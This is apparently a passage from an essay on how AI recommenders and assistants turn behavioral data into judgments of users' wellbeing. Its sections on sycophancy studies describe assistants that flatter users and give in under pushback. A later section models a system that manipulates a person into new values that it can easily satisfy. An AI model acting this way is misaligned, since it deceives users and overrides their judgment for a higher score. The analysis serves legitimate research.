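| Guilt | −13 | −19 |

Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still clearly affected people's choices after the model included happiness and overall satisfaction, so people were not choosing only to maximize those two. Correcting for errors in the ratings hardly changed this result. People's answers about happiness and satisfaction seem to give more weight to pleasant feelings, and less to unpleasant ones, than their choices do. Judging the games by either answer alone would substantially underestimate how good it was for people to choose the fairer options.

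### When a computer decides

Bernheim and colleagues express the results in dollars. They value each situation at the amount that would leave a participant equally well off if the computer assigned it to her, her partner got nothing, and she saw no alternative. Under those conditions, $4 is worth $4 by definition. Taking the same $4 herself was worth only $2.68 on average when the other option would have given her partner $0.50, and $2.31 when it would have given her partner $2.

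By this measure, the same division of money was worth more to participants when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves, by an average of $1.03 for selfish divisions and $0.37 for fairer ones. The gain from fairer divisions is more surprising, because participants reported less pride when the computer was generous on their behalf.

The gains were smaller when participants could see what the computer had rejected. They were still $0.76 better off when the computer picked a selfish division than if they had chosen it themselves, but the advantage for fairer divisions fell to $0.17, which was not statistically significant. So a learner that uses these results to judge a policy must also consider whether people will know what the alternatives were.

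A learner that assumes people's own choices show what others should choose for them will overestimate how much people dividing money gain when a government imposes a fair division instead of a selfish one. Part of the gain from choosing fairly is avoiding guilt, and they feel much less guilt when someone else decides. This doesn't show that the government should impose the selfish division, because the calculation covers only the wellbeing of the person dividing the money and leaves out her partner, who would get nothing under that division.

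In the opt-out games, the estimated value of playing can depend on the assumptions used. In one game, a participant could leave with a payment or stay and choose between $2 each and $4 for herself. If we assume that leaving by choice feels the same as never having had to choose, people's decisions imply that playing is worth $4.11 to them. The combined method gives $5.01. Having the option to leave made the game less pleasant, lowering its value to $4.25, and people also felt worse about leaving with a payment than about being assigned it. The two estimates differed by about as much in a second version, but there was no clear difference in a third.

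### What the combined method assumes

The method assumes that wellbeing consists in getting the mental states one prefers. A hedonist would agree that only mental states matter, but could reject weighting them by preference. If people avoid guilt more than its unpleasantness warrants, their choices will give it too much weight. Many desire theorists would accept that people's preferences set the weights but deny that people want only mental states, since people also care about things they will never learn of.

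The method also relies, to a limited extent, on anticipated feelings. If Norma expects guilt and gives up $5 to avoid it, her choice shows how much she wants to avoid guilt, even if she would not have felt any. To judge what happens to her under a policy, the researchers use the feelings she reports afterward, so she doesn't need to have predicted them. Her predictions must be accurate only when the learner evaluates an option she didn't take. But the reports also covered how people expected to feel after the study, so they involved some prediction. In a smaller group that rated present and future feelings separately, the two ratings were nearly identical. This is reassuring for choices involving a few dollars, but it is weak evidence about larger choices such as a career.

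Participants might also have adjusted their ratings to justify what they had chosen. Bernheim and colleagues checked this by having another group rate their feelings before choosing, and found no meaningful difference.

It is harder to check whether the weights stay the same when nobody is choosing. Weights estimated from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games very well, so they carry over from one kind of choice to another. But participants made no choices in the computer task, so the weights could not be tested the same way there. Bernheim and colleagues assume that who makes the decision affects people only through the feelings it causes. If that is true and the list of feelings is complete, the same weights apply.

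A feeling that matters in one setting may be missing from another. In one of their surveys, 468 people imagined regular reminders to plan their finances, health or careers, either because they had signed up or because the government required it. Anger differed most, and was much higher when the reminders were compulsory. Anger was not one of the seven feelings in the main experiment, and a computer that hands out a few dollars probably causes little of it. So the finding that people were better off when the computer decided can't simply be applied to governments. To include anger, a researcher would need to observe choices in which some options made people angrier than others.

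The weights are also averages across participants, so they would give the wrong score to someone who feels guilt as strongly as others do but minds it much less, or to someone who uses the rating scales unusually. With enough choices from each person, a learner could estimate separate weights, but this would require deciding which of that person's choices to base them on.

Suppose Mara cares only about how the evening feels and how she rates the day the next morning, and that she correctly predicts her ratings. Watching adds 2 points to the evening and takes 2 points off the morning rating. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, watching on eight of ten nights implies that the evening's weight is 0.7 higher than the morning's. Taking the lock on seven of ten days implies that it is 0.4 lower. Watching is better for her under the first weights, but sleeping is better under the second. Her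 choices and ratings conflict whatever the learner assumes, and the learner can resolve the conflict only by assuming which of them should be used to correct the others.

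## Assumptions built into AI systems meant to serve users' wellbeing

A recommender has to put something at the top of Mara's feed, even if nobody has settled whether to trust her choices or her ratings. In practice, its designers settle this when they choose a signal for it to learn from, such as viewing time or survey answers. By choosing a signal, they make a bridging assumption, whether or not they mean to.

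### Recommenders trained on engagement

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, which covers anything a user does with a post, such as clicking on it, sharing it or watching it to the end. This ranking serves users' wellbeing only if what holds their attention is also good for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. They lost something only if that time had been good for them, which is the assumption at issue. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they didn't like those posts.

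*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that has no financial motive for engagement and wants only to make its users better off, but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, who share one feed. While she is still interested, the reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, her interest continues with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts without deliberating, and with probability *p* an item appeals to it so much that the user goes straight on to the next one before her reflective self can decide to leave. The paper calls *p* the *moreishness* of the content, as with potato chips.

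The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* to her. The impulsive self then keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those costs her *W*. The average session is the sum of the two lengths, and its value to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If this would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses the invented values *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

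| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions lengthen from five videos to eight in both the second and third rows, but the change helps the user in one and harms her in the other. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish for as long as sessions grow, it reaches the last row, where one more step makes her quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always has zero value for the reflective self.

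Removing everything moreish would not solve the problem either, since a gripping video may also be good. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. The best feed for the reflective self then has a *p* of 0.5 and is worth 6 to her, compared with 5 when *p* is zero. Engagement is a good guide only until *p* reaches 0.5, after which it becomes a bad one. The model would matter less if impulsive reactions were rare, but *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that engagement data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

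Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self holds the person's "actual" preferences, so they give no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. A hedonist could object that this enjoyment counts too. If the numbers in the table measure pleasure, and each of the three extra videos in the third row also gives the user 1.5 points of pleasure that her reflective self ignores, that session is worth 6.5. The moreish feed is then better for her than the one she would have left after five videos.

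Platforms also track *retention*, whether users come back. Retention fits the two-selves model better because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. The group was slightly more active than other users after a month but less active after two years, which suggests that people eventually use a feed less when it contains more of this content. But in the model, the reflective self returns to any feed worth more than zero, so a platform that knew only that she kept returning could not tell the feed worth 8 from the one worth 2.

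### Recommenders that also ask

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' report were already using survey answers about particular posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system. Each day, some randomly chosen users see the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" after a video and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta groups the answers into two classes and trains a small model to predict them from the main recommender's existing predictions, so that it can estimate answers for users who never saw the question. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low estimate move down.

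In tests on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.8 percent. When surveyed, users said that only 48.3 percent of the videos Meta's previous rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent.

The bridging assumption is now that a video is good for someone if it matches her interests. This gives the wrong answer if Mara is watching a documentary about her favorite band at one in the morning and would be better off asleep, though it still seems safer than relying on her scrolling. She can truthfully answer 5 because the question is only about whether the video matches her interests, not whether she should be watching videos at all.

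Designers also have to decide how much survey answers count when they conflict with engagement. Meta presents higher engagement and retention as evidence that its survey model works. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) supports a survey-based signal by showing that it improves both. Such results give a company good reason to adopt a survey, but judging surveys by them favors questions whose answers agree with behavior. If users often wished they had stopped watching, a question that revealed this would probably reduce viewing time if its answers were used, and so fail the same test.

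Asking users which posts they want can also have drawbacks. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional and hostile political posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with. Someone who thinks understanding the world is part of a good life could count that as a loss, even if every user approved.

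Checking such systems directly against users' wellbeing is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, so a platform could choose the wrong signal and not notice for a long time.

### Assistants trained on approval

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that this method usually treats those judgments as noisily rational choices. If 80 of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a critical one, the system treats the flattering answer as better, just as it would conclude from Mara's eight late nights out of ten that watching is better for her. The bridging assumption is that an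 answer people approve of when they read it is also good for the person who asked.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattering answers affect users. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Some participants used a model that the researchers had modified to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterward, these participants were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, than people who used a less agreeable version. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that these participants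 rated the model's responses about 9 percent higher in quality.

A system that learned from these ratings would learn to flatter. It is less certain that the flattery made people worse off, because the experiment measured what they intended to do, not how their relationships or moods turned out. Some of them may have been in the right. In two related experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and flattery shifted their judgment even more. These results would worry an objective list theorist who counts friendship as part of wellbeing. A hedonist would want to know how people felt over the following weeks. An apology may also sometimes do more for the person who receives it than for the person who makes it.

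However, people don't always reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, two asked for mild or strong flattery, and the fourth left the model as it was. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the unmodified version 59.6 percent and the strongly flattering version 8.7 percent. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get comments on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the unmodified one.

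Approval therefore did little to distinguish a fairly reliable assistant from one that nearly always gave in. The final emails were about equally good with either version, so in that task the more accurate assistant had no clear benefit to offset its lower ratings. Feeling respected may also be part of a good conversation, and not just a bias to correct for. But someone asking about a drug's side effects has more to lose from an assistant that gives in.

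### Written standards and scores for flourishing

Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant differed from the others only in its written instructions. Developers can also write down how an assistant should treat its users, which at least puts the bridging assumption into words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company publishes the Model Spec, its guidelines for its models, partly so that people can see and dispute the tradeoffs built into a model.

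*Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version, under which an assistant "may politely push back" if a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". This wording separates a user's interests from what she asks for, so it fits the simplest desire theory less well. It is compatible with hedonism, an objective list or a theory that counts only informed desires. The assistant still defers to the user to some extent, because pushing back is weaker than refusing and she can insist.

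Suppose a climber asks an AI assistant for help training for a dangerous route. If her best interests are mainly her health and safety, the assistant should try to talk her out of it. If they are whatever she would want when she fully understood the risk, and she does understand it, the assistant should help her train. "Best interests" can mean either, so the developer or the model has to choose. An assistant that always chose safety would misjudge the interests of someone for whom climbing is the best thing in her life.

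Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different written standard, one that describes the role a system fills instead of its user's preferences. A good tutor, for example, corrects mistakes even when the pupil would prefer to hear that the essay is finished. The people affected would negotiate what each role requires. The approach works well for narrow tasks, because people can see that a tutor should correct the essay without judging the pupil's life as a whole. It helps less with a general assistant that Mara consults about her evenings, because people who disagree about what is good for her will also disagree about whether a good assistant would mention the time.

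A developer may also want to score how well an assistant helps people *flourish*, or live well in a broad sense. This requires a list of dimensions and a way to combine them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) is about economies and institutions, not tests of AI models, but it sets out the choices that any such measure involves. Its dimensions include health, agency, security, relationships and meaning, and a companion framework by Ruan and two coauthors supplies the indicators. Anyone using the approach must also state whose flourishing counts, over what period, compared with what, and how to distribute it. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, arguing that a formula should follow these value judgments instead of hiding them.

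The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the list of dimensions being scored. Suppose one assistant scores 9 for supporting users' health and 3 for supporting their relationships, while another scores 5.5 for both. A plain average puts the first ahead, by 6 to 5.5. Ruan holds that a gain on one dimension can't make up for a critical failure on another. If any score below 4 counts as a critical failure, the second assistant wins. Both rules are applied to the same answers, so the result depends on which rule the designers chose.

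A list like this leans toward an objective list theory, although including agency gives some weight to a user's own choices. An assistant could still score lower on the benchmark for helping someone who is content living in isolation plan another year alone.

### When the system changes the person

A feed can change what its users want, and the flattering assistant changed what its users believed, but the discussion so far has assumed that the person stays the same while the system learns about her. Ruan warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. If a manipulative advertisement persuades people to buy a product, a system that learns from purchases may infer that they really like it.

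Armstrong and Mindermann model this in an appendix to their paper. A system chooses once, at the start, whether to leave a person alone or *override* her. If it overrides her, she then acts to maximize some other reward function that the system has picked. Suppose Mara, left alone, is perfectly rational and goes to bed on time, because sleep is worth 10 to her and watching is worth 6. The app could instead send her so many well-chosen notifications that she always stays up. Three accounts fit her behavior both with and without the notifications.

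| Judgment under the notifications | What watching is then worth to her | Effect of the notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Still rational | 12 | She gains 2 |
| Bypassed | 12, by coincidence | She gains 2 |
| Bypassed | 6, as before | She loses 4 |

Her behavior rules out a fourth account, on which she is rational throughout and her values never change, because she would then still go to bed. If the learner assumes she remains rational, only the first account is left, and the notifications appear to serve her. If it assumes the notifications bypass her judgment, the natural reading is the third account, on which the app has manipulated her. Nothing she does can distinguish these two accounts, so the learner's conclusion about whether the app helped or manipulated her depends on what it assumes about her planner.

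Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. A system overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behavior scores much worse by that function than it could have. On the third account, the notifications leave Mara 4 points worse off, so they count as overriding. But applying the definition requires her true reward function, which the learner lacks. The definition also has no natural zero, since a system that could make an imperfect person perfectly rational and doesn't would count as overriding her too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would use to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

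Even a system that rates the third account as almost certainly right may score higher by interfering. Suppose the app gives the changed-values accounts a total probability of only 1 percent. Sending the notifications then scores 0.01 × 12 + 0.99 × 6, or about 6.1, which is less than the 10 for leaving her alone. But the app can choose which want to create. Perhaps it could give her a craving that keeps her up for only a few minutes, so that the night is still worth 9.9 by her old values and is worth 30 by her new ones. This scores 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 9.9, or about 10.1, which is more than leaving her alone. A very unlikely account of her values can therefore determine what the system does if the system is free to give her new values that are easy to satisfy.

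If Mara is not rational to begin with, the case for taking control away from her doesn't depend on the unlikely account. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. On the discounting account, an app that took control and put Mara to bed would save her the 4 points she loses each night she stays up, but on the changing-tastes account, it would take away the evening she most wanted.

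### Aspirations instead of momentary choices

If people's momentary choices and approval are poor guides to their wellbeing, and an AI system can induce both, the system might do better to learn from what people hope for when they reflect. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for training AI on the values people aspire to rather than the preferences they reveal. Their main evidence is the gap between the two. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern. In an international survey they cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI, yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own study were least satisfied with the assistant that put accuracy first.

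Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum standard, or *floor*, with four parts. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, not by whether the client liked the plan. They expect that a system trained only on outcomes might learn to lie to people for their own good, because inflated confidence in a treatment can help a patient stick to it, so they treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The floor is therefore not purely a standard of wellbeing, since it would forbid a lie that left the patient better off.

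Critics could call the floor a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defense of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popularity, such as the facts or the outcome. Their reply is fairly convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone must first decide which outcome to measure. Kazeev and Phan base that choice on the user's goal.

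But a user can have several goals, and someone has to decide which of her statements express her aspirations. At noon Mara may say that she wants to be a person who sleeps properly. On holiday she may say, just as thoughtfully, that she is tired of being sensible and wants to enjoy her evenings. An assistant can tell her accurately and honestly how tired she will be tomorrow, but it can't work out from accuracy and honesty alone which statement to act on. Kazeev and Phan treat many such conflicts as legitimate tradeoffs on which people may differ.

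Kazeev and Phan also don't accept everything that people endorse on reflection. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and argue that AI should not adopt such views just because they are common. Many of these adults presumably hold the belief sincerely and want the best for children, so it can't be dismissed as a momentary impulse, though excluding it may well be right. Kazeev and Phan would also reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative of negotiating standards, because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement.

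Asking people at greater length doesn't remove the need to choose, either. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted from social media and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48 percent of the time and the ordinary one 29 percent of the time, and were otherwise neutral. This is encouraging for learning from aspirations, but when someone describes the feed she hopes for and then prefers the old one, a designer has to decide whether she gave in to habit or learned that she was wrong about what she wanted.

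## The case that fixing the assumptions is choosing a theory of wellbeing

When designers pick a signal for a feed or an assistant to learn from, they make a bridging assumption. They also seem to take a side, at least in practice, in the dispute between hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists.

### The argument from rankings

1. With its bridging assumptions fixed, a learner turns any body of data about people's lives into a ranking of those lives, from better to worse for the people living them.
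2. A theory of wellbeing, applied to the facts about the same lives, also gives a ranking.
3. If two theories rank a pair of lives in opposite orders, no single ranking can agree with both.
4. So whenever the learner ranks such a pair, its ranking goes against at least one of the theories.
5. Anyone who acts on the learner's ranking therefore acts as if that theory were wrong about the pair.

If this is right, fixing the assumptions settles in practice what the theorists dispute. The argument applies even if the designers have no theory in mind and choose their signal by tossing a coin. A learner can avoid step 4 by declining to rank a pair, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does when choices conflict. But an app still has to show Mara something, so whatever it uses to break the tie ends up ranking the pair.

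Even a choice of measure that looks purely technical can favor one theory of wellbeing over another. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) discusses the U-index, Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's proposed measure of the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. Suppose Ana is mildly bored for two hours a day, Ben is in severe pain for one, and their days are otherwise equally pleasant. The U-index ranks Ben as better off, but Bentham would rank Ana as better off because he counted intensity as well as duration. A statistician might choose the index only because it avoids asking how unpleasant each state is, but that choice still conflicts with Bentham's view. Better instruments will resolve some of the disagreements between measures of wellbeing, but not those about what researchers should measure.

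### Five assumptions about Mara

Mara's data don't settle many of the facts that theories of wellbeing apply to, so we have to suppose some. Suppose an evening of videos is more pleasant for her than an early night, and the next day feels much the same either way. At one in the morning, what she wants most is another video. When she thinks about her life as a whole, as she does at noon and the next morning, she wants to be someone who goes to bed on time, and learning more about sleep would not change her mind. Sleep is also good for her health.

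On these facts, a hedonist would say that watching is better for her. So would someone who accepts what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *present desire theory*, which says that people are better off the more their current desires are fulfilled. A *global* desire theorist, who gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, would say that sleep is better for her, as would an objective list theorist who gives health more weight than an evening's enjoyment.

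In the table, an assumption fits a theory if both imply the same verdict on these facts, and excludes it if they imply opposite verdicts. The first theory in the third column gives the most direct reason for the assumption.

| What counts as evidence | Better for Mara | Theories it fits | Theories it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at night | Watching | Present desire theory, hedonism | Global desire theory, a list that puts health first |
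| Choices at noon | Sleeping | Global desire theory, a list that puts health first | Present desire theory, hedonism |
| Feelings in the moment | Watching | Hedonism, present desire theory | Global desire theory, a list that puts health first |
| Judgment the next morning | Sleeping | Global desire theory, a list that puts health first | Present desire theory, hedonism |
| Sleep and health, whatever she says | Sleeping | A list that puts health first, global desire theory | Present desire theory, hedonism |

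Each assumption in the table excludes something, so none is neutral. But the five assumptions produce only two verdicts, and each verdict fits two theories. So someone who knew only that an app tells Mara to go to bed could not tell whether its designers cared about her health, her plans or her morning ratings.

The entries also depend on the facts. If late nights left her miserable all the next day, a hedonist would favor sleep, but a learner that asked about her feelings only in the evening would still favor the videos. So counting her feelings in the moment doesn't by itself make a learner hedonist, because the learner also needs a premise about which moments to ask about.

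Global desire theorists and informed desire theorists can disagree about what is best for someone, though they agree about Mara because we supposed that more information would not change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and may now stay as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays, because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. A learner that trusts considered choices would conclude that staying is best for him, and a global desire theorist might agree. An informed desire theorist, who counts only informed desires, would ask what he would want if he understood all three lives.

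### What economists say they assume

Some economists openly accept a theory of wellbeing. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a planner who decides for someone else and judges that person's wellbeing by that person's own desires. In a footnote, they explain that this planner "subscribes to Desire Satisfaction Theory". The theory affects their argument. They avoid relying on what people mean by "happiness" partly because people often reject happiness as the standard when they choose, but a hedonist could accept that finding and still use happiness as the standard.

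These researchers accept a desire theory, but it doesn't follow that everyone who relies on choices must. In a 2008 lecture on behavioral welfare economics, Bernheim gave three possible reasons for deferring to people's choices. Choices may be good proxies for wellbeing, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. A hedonist who thinks people usually know what they enjoy could accept the first reason. Someone who distrusts officials could accept the second, whatever she believes about wellbeing. A person who respects choice for its own sake can admit that people sometimes choose what is worse for them.

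Other economists deny making any claim about wellbeing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions some who use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's ranking of her options. This usage is consistent, but it can't guide someone who wants Mara's life to go better unless he adds that options higher in her ranking are better for her. Step 4 would then apply to him.

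Those who accept a desire theory still have to say which desires count. Fumagalli distinguishes three kinds of theory, which count a person's actual preferences, the preferences she can form with accurate information and careful judgment, or those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law* (2003), argues that any plausible preference theory also relies on objective standards. Her example is Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who meets nearly every request with "I would prefer not to". He ends up in prison, prefers not to eat, and starves. He has satisfied his preferences, but hardly anyone would think his life went well.

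A defender of informed preferences could reply that Bartleby would have wanted to eat if he had seen his situation clearly. A learner that discounted his refusals for this reason would need a standard for what counts as seeing clearly, so "desire theory" does not fully describe its assumptions.

### How one assumption can suit several theories

A theory of wellbeing is about what makes a life good, whereas a bridging assumption only has to identify evidence of how good a life is. Many thermometers show temperature by the length of a column of liquid, and people can use one without thinking that temperature is a length. Similarly, a hedonist can use Mara's choices as evidence of her pleasure without thinking that getting what she chooses is good in itself.

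*The markers of wellbeing* (Taylor, 2015) develops this idea for governments that want to measure wellbeing without settling what it is. A *marker* is something that, according to every mainstream theory, is part of wellbeing, reliably produces it or reliably indicates it. Health is one of Taylor's nine markers. Many objective list theorists consider it part of wellbeing. Hedonists can accept it as a marker because illness usually brings discomfort and distress. Desire theorists can accept it because people want to be healthy and need health to get many other things they want. So people who hold any of these theories could adopt the last assumption in Mara's table.

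A marker only has to be right most of the time, in a variety of contexts, so it can be wrong about a particular person. Taylor gives no precise threshold for how often it must be right. In our example, a hedonist who used health as a marker would send Mara to bed, even though hedonism implies that watching is better for her. The hedonist might still think the marker works well enough across a whole population.

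Some theories may never disagree about a case. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories, on which a life goes well if the person living it judges that it does, always give the same verdicts as Parfit's global desire theory, and may be the same theory. Other theories give the same verdicts for different reasons. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences make a life go well, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. *Classifying theories of welfare* (Woodard 2012) proposes classifying theories separately by what they count as good for people and by why. The argument from rankings concerns only what is good for people. Even if a learner ranked every possible life as this hedonist would, its designers would not have chosen between the two explanations.

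How much the choice of theory matters also depends on how often the theories conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, describes a cycle in which virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving those goals brings satisfaction and happiness. If lives usually worked like this, a system that promoted any one of these would tend to promote the others. A blog post, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, argues that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity. It calls the correlation perfectly negative, which is surely too strong, since loneliness can take away both meaning and positive emotion.

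Theories of wellbeing agree when one life is better in almost every respect, and tend to conflict when people have to give up one good thing for another. Nearly every theorist would prefer a healthy life with good friends to a sick and lonely one. But ordinary life also includes choices where the theories conflict, such as Mara's evening and the decision of the medical students who gave prestige much more weight when ranking their options than when predicting their happiness.

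### Three strengths of commitment

"Choosing a theory" can mean any of three things:

- *Exclusion*: the learner's ranking goes against the theory's ranking in at least one case, so the learner cannot be right everywhere if the theory is true.
- *Ordinary agreement*: the learner's ranking matches the theory's in the situations people normally face.
- *Full agreement*: the two rankings match in every possible situation.

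The argument from rankings shows only that when two theories conflict about a pair of lives, a learner that ranks the pair rules out at least one of them. The learner's other rankings may not match the other theory's. Suppose a learner scores each of Mara's possible evenings for pleasure and for how well it fits her plans for her life, then averages the two scores. The scores below are invented.

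| Evening | Pleasure | Fit with her plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos until two | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| One video, then bed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Straight to bed | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

A hedonist would rank videos until two first, one video second and going straight to bed last, and a global desire theorist would reverse that order. The learner ranks one video first, going straight to bed second and videos until two last. Its ranking matches the hedonist's in placing one video above none, and the desire theorist's on the other two pairs, so it is inconsistent with both theories. It may match some hybrid theory, but the designers could have arrived at it without believing that theory or having heard of it.

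Full agreement can even be impossible. Lewinsohn-Zamir describes a woman who is happy because she believes that her family, friends and colleagues love and respect her, when they actually hate her. A second woman could have exactly the same experiences but have family and friends who really do love her. The two women would make the same choices, give the same ratings and have the same brain scans. A learner with only these data must rank their lives as equal, however it weights the data. A simple hedonist would agree, but a desire theorist would say the second woman's life is better, because both women want to be loved and only she is. To match the desire theorist's ranking, the learner would need data about the family and friends. So restricting the data to what happens in and around one person excludes many theories before anyone decides how to interpret the data.

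Someone can also believe a theory that her assumptions exclude. The hedonist who uses health as a marker goes against hedonism on some of Mara's nights, but she is still a hedonist. She accepts some errors because health is a convenient measure. The argument establishes what her learner does on those nights, not what she believes. Defenders of the evidential view, who treat preferences as evidence of wellbeing rather than as what wellbeing consists in, can therefore accept every step of the argument.

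### When a system can create unusual situations

Taylor asks us to suppose that people who smile more have higher wellbeing, although smiling itself does nothing for them. A government could then use smiles to measure wellbeing, but it would be foolish to give people drugs that made their faces smile. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, notes that unless an indicator is causally connected to wellbeing, we have no reason to expect the correlation to last once a policy acts on the indicator.

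How well an imperfect indicator of wellbeing works depends heavily on what the learner can do. It can work very well if the learner only chooses among Mara's ordinary evenings. Suppose that across those evenings, the learner's score and Mara's actual wellbeing both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. The two will rank a random pair of evenings in the same order about 86 percent of the time. If the learner picks the highest-scoring of a thousand such evenings, Mara's wellbeing will on average be about 2.9 standard deviations above her mean, compared with 3.2 for the evening that is actually best.

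Now suppose the system can also create a new kind of evening, with a score 5 standard deviations above normal and wellbeing 1 standard deviation below. The learner will almost certainly pick it. The score is still as accurate about ordinary evenings, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the problem. Agreement between score and wellbeing on ordinary evenings is enough only while the learner is limited to choosing among evenings like those.

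In an extreme case, a system could put Mara in Nozick's experience machine, which would give her a lifetime of convincing but unreal experiences. Her feelings would be as pleasant as possible, and she would rate every day a 10. If the machine also looked after her body, she would sleep well and stay healthy. A learner that measured her wellbeing by her feelings, her morning judgments or her health would score the machine highly, even though on an ordinary night her feelings favored videos and the other two measures favored sleep.

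People who had good reason to use these signals might object to the result. A global desire theorist may have trusted Mara's morning ratings because they reflected how well her life matched her plans. If she planned to have real friends, the ratings no longer reflect that match in the machine. An objective list theorist may have used health as a marker because healthy people usually have more of the other goods on the list, but in the machine Mara is healthy without having friends or knowing much about her real situation. A hedonist might object too. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) describes Fred Feldman's *truth-adjusted hedonism*, on which pleasure in something false adds less to wellbeing than the same pleasure in something true. Mara's pleasure at having written a novel would then count for less in the machine, though it would feel the same to her.

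Mara's choice would depend on whether someone asked her before or after she entered the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants in one study and 71 percent in another were unwilling to plug in. But when people imagined that they were already in a machine, only 13 percent chose to leave for reality. Researchers attribute the difference mainly to *status quo bias*, a tendency to stick with whatever one already has. The 13 percent figure comes from a small study, but when a later study asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, 55 percent chose the machine. A system that relied on choices could therefore put Mara in the machine, ask her afterward, and take her wish to stay as evidence that she was better off there.

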